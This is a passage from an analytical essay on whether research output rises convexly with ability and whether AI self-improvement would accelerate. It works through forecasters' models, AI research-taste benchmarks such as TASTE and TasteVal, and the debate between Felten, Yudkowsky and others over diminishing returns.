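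Davidson says that both halves of this conversion are unrealistic, because skill is not equivalent to numbers and adding parallel researchers helps only up to a point. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel out, since the large numbers stand for higher quality rather than actual people. The method therefore reuses the constant-percentage curve and its assumption that the last SD adds the same percentage as the first.

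He has two estimates of how much a tenfold rise in effective compute would speed up research through better researchers. The assumptions in his own model imply a factor of 4. Combining the survey from *AI 2027* with Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute it takes to move up the human range gave him 2.2. We can roughly reproduce the second figure by assuming that the gap from median to best is 3 SD and worth a factor of 6.25, which makes 1.2 SD worth 6.25^(1.2/3), or about 2.1.

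| Speed-up per tenfold rise in effective compute | After one rise | After three | After six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and Greenblatt's estimate | 2.2 | 11 | 113 |
| Davidson's own model | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

A factor of less than two at the first step compounds to a factor of 36 after six steps. Davidson conceded that he may have given too much weight to quality. But the lower figure may be too low, because Greenblatt assumed that part of each tenfold rise would go into more and faster copies. Davidson also suspects that a survey comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best would find a larger return, since the most able person can find ideas that nobody else could. The conjecture is reasonable, but he has no measurement to support it.

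### What a small lead is worth

None of these curves gives a slightly better researcher a large advantage. On the taste model's curve, a researcher half an SD ahead gets 3.7^(0.5/3), or about 1.24, times as much output from the same experiments, and so does in 12 months what an equally equipped rival does in about 15.

The choice of estimate for the human gap barely changes the value of a small lead, but it greatly changes the extrapolation to +9 SD. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, August 2026) gives three estimates of the gap. Lifland raised his from 3.7 to 4 after seeing an unpublished evaluation of AI research taste, Kokotajlo kept his at 4, and Halstead, giving estimates for the first time, used 4.35. The table assumes that the best researcher is 3 SD above the median.

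| Best researcher's output relative to the median | Extra output from a lead of half an SD | Output at +9 SD relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 (taste, 2025 survey) | 22% | 34 |
| 3.7 (taste, 2025 model) | 24% | 51 |
| 4 (taste, Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) | 26% | 64 |
| 4.35 (taste, Halstead, 2026) | 28% | 82 |
| 6.25 (all skills, 2025 survey) | 36% | 244 |

A rival could also close a lead of half an SD quickly. At 1.2 SD per tenfold rise in effective compute, the rival would need about 2.6 times as much. Greenblatt puts the normal growth of effective compute at 15-fold a year, so this would take about four months.

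In these forecasts, huge differences in accomplishment come from an AI that is many standard deviations ahead, so they don't support the idea from the forum post about Einstein that a slight edge near the top is enough. A small lead could become decisive only if the rewards go to whoever finishes first, or if the lead grows.

### When a lead grows

Convexity and compounding are easy to confuse. A convex curve describes how output rises with ability at a given moment, whereas compounding means that a researcher's output increases the researcher's ability, which raises output again. Human scientists can compound only slightly, by learning and by attracting money and colleagues, but an AI that does AI research could improve its own successor.

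A simple model shows when this process speeds up. Suppose that an AI company has a fixed amount of computing power, and that its software becomes twice as efficient. Two things change:

- The AI is now a better researcher, so it works 2^*m* times as fast.
- The easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research.

The time for the next doubling is the amount of research divided by the speed, so compared with the last doubling it changes by a factor of

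2^β / 2^*m* = 2^(β − *m*)

If *m* is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If *m* is smaller, each doubling takes longer. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland expressed the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* is *m*/β.

In the median case that AI Futures Project published in December 2025, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315. A doubling of efficiency makes the AI 19 percent faster at research, but the next doubling requires 24 percent more research, so it takes about 5 percent longer. Research speed doubles after about four doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In this case, taste rises convexly with ability but does not compound fast enough to accelerate progress. However, the parameters are very uncertain, and progress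 accelerated in 38 percent of the simulations.

Progress can also accelerate when the curve is not convex. Suppose output is proportional to ability, so the curve is a straight line, and each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling also doubles the speed of research, so the next one takes only three quarters as long.

The human curve affects only *m*, which also depends on how many SDs the AI gains from each doubling. If taste rises 3.7-fold over 3 SD, an *m* of 0.248 corresponds to about 1.3 SD per tenfold rise in effective compute, close to Greenblatt's estimate. For progress to accelerate with nothing else changed, the best researcher would need 5.3 times the median researcher's taste, instead of 3.7 times.

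By the same threshold, a tenfold rise would have to speed up research by more than 10^0.315, or about 2.1 times. The median taste model gives 1.8, and Davidson's two estimates are 2.2 and 4. These forecasters therefore disagree about whether progress would accelerate, although they all use a constant-percentage curve. The comparison is rough because Davidson makes his own estimate of how quickly research gets harder. His best guess for *r* was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2.

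The 2026 estimates put the taste model closer to the threshold or past it. The three forecasters differ on both the human gap and how fast they expect AI taste to improve. On the model's scale for that speed, Lifland raised his figure from 2.1 to 2.3, Halstead chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his at 3. If the December figure used Lifland's earlier values, scaling it up gives him an *m* of about 0.29, still below the threshold of 0.315, and puts Halstead at 0.36 and Kokotajlo at 0.38. But *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also includes a delay that the simple model leaves out. A company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which slows the process whatever *m* is.

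The same condition determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two companies have equal computing power, don't learn from each other, and differ by 10 percent in software efficiency. The table shows the lead once the follower's software has become 1,000 times as efficient, assuming β is 0.315.

| *r* (*m*/β) | Lead at the start | Lead after the follower's 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (AI Futures Project's median case) | 10% | 6% |
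| 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 (Davidson's later estimate) | 10% | 16% |
| 2.0 (Davidson's estimate in 2022) | 10% | 160% |

In every row, the follower stays the same number of months behind because it goes through the same stages later. The leader's efficiency advantage grows only if progress speeds up. When *r* is 2, a short delay eventually leads to a very large difference in what the two companies' systems can do. When *r* is slightly above 1, the advantage hardly changes over a 1,000-fold improvement, and a rival that has somewhat more computing power or copies the leader's methods could easily overtake the leader.

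## Whether the human curve holds for AI systems

The forecasters place an AI at one point on a human scale, such as nine standard deviations above the median researcher, and use the human curve to estimate its output. Critics reply that AI ability is too uneven to describe with a single number, that output also depends on things intelligence can't replace, and that each gain in intelligence may add less than the last.

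### One score for uneven abilities

A single score describes a person fairly well because human abilities are correlated. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to be good at arithmetic. An AI system's abilities need not be correlated in this way. The chess program Komodo plays far better than Magnus Carlsen but can't do arithmetic. Language models can do far more than Komodo, but even within AI research they are much better at some tasks than others.

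In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can recognise a good research proposal. An AI wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with high confidence. Researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal as that researcher 77 percent of the time. The 19 AI models did so between 41 and 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

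Even the top score of 60 percent may be luck. About 95 percent of people guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent, and the best of 19 guessers would typically score about 60. But the top model, Anthropic's Fable 5, rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at its highest, which suggests some real ability.

The 77 percent overstates what one expert can do alone. It comes from clear cases that the first researcher had discussed with a colleague, while the models judged by themselves. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53 percent of the time. The models also did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to. When they weren't shown the question, they did 17 percentage points better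 on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

AI models do much better at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI did the programming, so the first model's coding skill hardly mattered. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

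Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing human experts and AI models needed to reach the same result. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert.

This result can be converted to the taste model's SD scale. On average, three experts attempted each problem, and the best of three is typically 0.85 SD above the median. On the model's curve, that expert has 1.4 times the median researcher's taste, and Opus 5.5 has about 3.3 times the median. This places Opus 5.5 at +2.8 SD, close to the best human researcher in the model, though the confidence interval runs from about +1.2 to +4.2 SD.

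The earlier Opus 5 roughly matched the experts on four of the *TasteVal* problems, with a multiplier of 1.12, but did no better than chance on *TASTE*. A likely reason is that *TasteVal* supplies the problem and a score that shows whether an experiment has helped, while *TASTE* requires judging which problem and approach are worthwhile. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on those four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had still seen their scores.

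Models also seem better at producing good experiments than at choosing among them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models read seven new papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. Other AI systems then ran all 415 experiments and, from the results, judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. A model's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had proposed first. All the judges were AI models, so the ratings may share the weaknesses that *TASTE* found.

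Uneven skills don't necessarily make an AI less productive than the human curve predicts. Suppose research output is the product of skill at choosing problems and skill at running experiments. An AI half as good as the median researcher at choosing problems and ten times as good at running experiments would produce five times as much. Once it matched the median researcher at choosing problems, it would produce ten times as much. If forecasters define a milestone as doing the whole job, an AI's weakest skill determines when it reaches that milestone, and by then it may be far above human level at everything else.

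A person may still have to do the parts of a project that AI does badly, and that person's time then limits how fast the project can go. Suppose a person chooses the problem, which takes a tenth of the project's time, and AI does the rest instantly. The project then goes ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its part won't speed the project up any further.

### When something else runs short

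Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. In their model, production needs both physical work and intelligence. A school needs classrooms and teachers as well as good teaching materials, and a meal needs a cook as well as a recipe. AI can improve the materials and the recipe, but the physical work still has to be done.

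A simplified version of their formula is

output = (½*P*^ρ + ½*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *P* is physical production, *I* is intelligence and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other. If ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes. The table keeps *P* at 1 and increases only intelligence.

| Intelligence | Output, complements (ρ = −1) | Output, substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
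|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | Unlimited |

Kording and Marinescu assume that intelligence and physical work are complements to the same degree as labour and capital in manufacturing. Under that assumption, the first doubling of intelligence raises output by a third, and all later increases together raise it by only another half. They chose the degree of complementarity by analogy, and it largely determines the result.

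They also cite the Swedish plateau among top earners as evidence that returns to intelligence level off, but such a plateau can arise even if pay keeps rising with ability.

The ceiling stays fixed only while physical capacity, *P*, is fixed. If *P* doubles, the ceiling doubles, so in the model output can grow as fast as people or machines can build factories, laboratories and robots. Yudkowsky expects an intelligent system to put its effort into whatever is scarce, including faster tools. He points out that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep. The equipment sits idle during those hours, so the researchers must be the scarcer input. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their instruments, so faster thinking would help them less.

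Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if AI could solve protein structure prediction by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, but nanotechnology of this kind has not followed. This shows that a cognitive breakthrough can leave a great deal of physical and scientific work to do. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who imagined a superintelligence doing that work.

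In AI research, the scarce physical input is computing power for experiments. The complements model may be misleading in this case, because better research taste makes each experiment more informative. Taste then multiplies *P* in the formula, which raises the ceiling on output. Kording and Marinescu would answer that intelligence can at best bring people to maximum efficiency with the physical inputs they have. The disagreement is therefore about how far researchers are from that maximum.

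*TasteVal* gives limited evidence on one part of this question, which is how well models can predict experimental results. A researcher who could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and measured the errors relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors, so they can still improve at this skill, but at most by about the same amount again.

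### Chess ratings and computing power

More thinking may bring diminishing returns even when nothing else is in short supply. In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue this on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. Computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year for decades, and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, yet the ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly, by about 50 points a year. Felten argued that if designing better machines is like chess, a self-improving AI will not set off an intelligence explosion.

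Readers objected that chess ratings are already logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 percent, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, every year, so chess programs improved exponentially when measured by odds.

As with test scores, the choice of scale decides whether the growth looks linear or exponential. Felten accepted this in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He preferred the ordinary chess rating because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. But these customs don't show that equal steps in rating are equal steps in skill.

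Part of Felten's point holds on either scale, because output grew more slowly than the inputs even when measured in odds, the scale that favours his critics. The odds grew by 33 percent a year while computing power grew by 60 percent, and better algorithms also contributed.

His step from chess to self-improvement is weaker. He assumed that a machine's yearly gain in intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, which gives growth only slightly faster than a straight line. On that assumption, designers of constant ability would add a constant amount each year, but the engineers who built computer chips added a roughly constant percentage. If those engineers ran on the chips they designed, Yudkowsky argues, the first doubling of speed would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, and all the doublings together would take no more than 36 months.

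Yudkowsky doesn't take that forecast literally, and he concedes that chip companies probably kept adding researchers to maintain their pace. Felten and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from similar histories because they disagree about how much harder each improvement is than the last. Chess ratings can't settle that disagreement because chess programs didn't design their successors.

Some tasks also have a limit that no intelligence can pass. Felten gives the example of a chess player who makes one imperfect move in every 100. About half of her 50-move games are perfect, and she at least draws those against a perfect opponent. She therefore gets at least a quarter of the points, which puts her within about 200 rating points of a perfect player. Felten cites research that suggested a maximum rating of around 3600. On that estimate, perfect play is about 720 points above Carlsen's peak,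 roughly as far as that peak is above a player just short of master level.

The value of better performance can also level off before performance does. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* (Freedom to Tinker, 2018) considers systems such as face recognition, whose performance is measured by an error rate. In Felten's simple model, value rises mainly within one range of performance and hardly changes below or above it. A phone that fails to recognise its owner half the time is useless, one that fails once in 1,000 attempts is very useful, and one that fails once in a million is hardly more useful. Under this model, output is convex at first and concave later. Felten adds that the real gain may be larger, because a better system can make other tasks easier or lead people to use it more.

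### Predicting far ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can forecast elections much better than trained people already do. They also raise a related limit, that small errors in some systems grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the initial error has grown 64-fold. It is then useful for 12 days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 20. The useful range grows with the logarithm of accuracy, so the curve is concave.

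If running a company or a country depends on such forecasts, a very able planner may have only a small advantage over a good one. Many Swedish chief executives have unremarkable test scores, which fits this view but also fits a straight line between ability and income. The argument is weaker when a planner can act, see the result and correct course. For example, a researcher who gets a result every few hours can adjust the work without knowing what will happen next year.

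### Whether intelligence gets harder to improve

Yudkowsky considers an extreme case of diminishing returns, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", where an AI that invests an amount of work *w* in improving itself gains only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.91. If the AI puts that gain back into the work, it has 1,006.91 units to invest, but the gain rises only to 6.915, so self-improvement stops almost at once.

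He thinks human evolution is evidence against this. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the fossil record should show progress slowing. He also notes that people evolved to hunt and to outwit one another, so it would be surprising if their brains were close to the best design for computer science.

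The evolutionary evidence is indirect because it concerns how hard it was to evolve better brains, while the human output curve concerns what people with better brains produce. Yudkowsky calls his summary of the fossil record oversimplified and says that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could have hidden an increase in difficulty. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) finds the growth assumptions behind such arguments implausible and argues that the leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't justify them.

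*TasteVal* has more direct evidence, but it is mixed. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But their final scores, measured after the full 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. If both trends hold, each recent doubling of the multiplier came with an increase of only about 15 percent in the final score.

The two measures differ because progress on a problem slows once the easy improvements are gone. Suppose an expert's score rises by 5 percent each time computing time doubles. An AI whose score is 5 percent higher at every stage reaches the expert's final score in half the time, so it has a multiplier of 2. This helps a company that wants the same result sooner, but a company that wants the best result its computers can produce gains only 5 percent. The forecasters' taste curve corresponds to the multiplier, so it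 can rise steeply while results improve much more slowly.

### Ideas that nobody else would have

Davidson conjectures that the most able person can find ideas beyond everyone else's reach. Yudkowsky describes a parallel case, a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, who chose their moves by vote. Four young chess stars guided the team, which played far better than its best members would have alone. Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example considerably.

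Yudkowsky also argues that people can't set a reliable limit on what a much more intelligent system could do, because it would look for possibilities nobody has thought of. A person in the eleventh century could not have listed the inventions of the twenty-first. Such a system would use the profitable surprises and ignore the rest, so he thinks our ignorance of these possibilities should raise our estimate of what it could achieve. He admits that this kind of argument seems impossible to defeat and is therefore insensitive to the facts. It is a reason to distrust confident upper limits, but we can't use it to determine whether output would rise convexly.

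So far, AI systems show little sign of this advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. It found recombinations and modifications of known methods but no new components. The human experts' submissions had no new components either. About 20 percent of the experts' submissions followed a known recipe, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent modified one. On problems of this size, good researchers apparently don't need new ideas, so the test can't show whether AI is worse than people at having them.

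*IdeaTaste* (2026) is more informative because it compares AI proposals with later human research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, and the benchmark measured how closely they matched papers from 2026. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated the AI proposals below the real papers, and the gap was largest for how likely the work was to succeed. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. If the models were finding good ideas that people had missed, those proposals should have done unusually well.

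Different models, and copies of the same model, also tend to have the same idea. For one of the papers in *rTaste*, the four larger models, both alone and in teams, all wrote down the same experiment first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in ways the reviewers thought few researchers would list. Models that were about equally good at producing useful experiments varied a lot in this originality, which also makes it harder to measure research ability on a single scale.

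These results come from current systems, which match or somewhat exceed experts on some tasks and fall short of them on others. They don't show what a system far better than any human at choosing research directions would find.

### Effects on AI research in late 2026

By October 2026, AI companies reported that AI systems wrote much of their code, but people still made the main research choices. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. This is relevant to the objection about uneven ability, since companies have left to people the kind of choice in which AI performs worst on *TASTE*. Companies may also do this out of caution, regardless of how well AI would choose.

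AI agents also have trouble judging evidence. According to Kanke, a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were poor at recognising when they had enough evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a similar problem in Fable 5.1. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could mistake noise for progress. An AI with this weakness can run many more experiments than a person without learning correspondingly more.

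In 2026, Tom Cunningham and co-authors estimated whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn summarise the result using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Self-sustaining progress requires each extra point on the index to raise effective research effort by about 17 percent. Cunningham and his co-authors estimated the actual increase at about 9 percent, based on speed-ups that AI companies reported. On this estimate, AI's contribution was not yet growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research, which bears on the objection about diminishing returns.

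Their estimate left out research taste. On *TasteVal*, taste has doubled every 4.6 index points since December 2025, an increase of about 16 percent per point. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, adding this increase to the estimate would make progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and his co-authors consider plausible. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figure into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's estimates for everything else. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent.

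They call these extrapolations naive. Both calculations assume that taste improves as fast in large company experiments as on one processor, although the *TasteVal* problems are small and easy to score. The second also assumes that skill at choosing problems, which *TasteVal* doesn't measure, improves at the same rate.

The result also depends heavily on how much human work remains. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of Cunningham's range. Once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending, progress doesn't sustain itself anywhere in that range.
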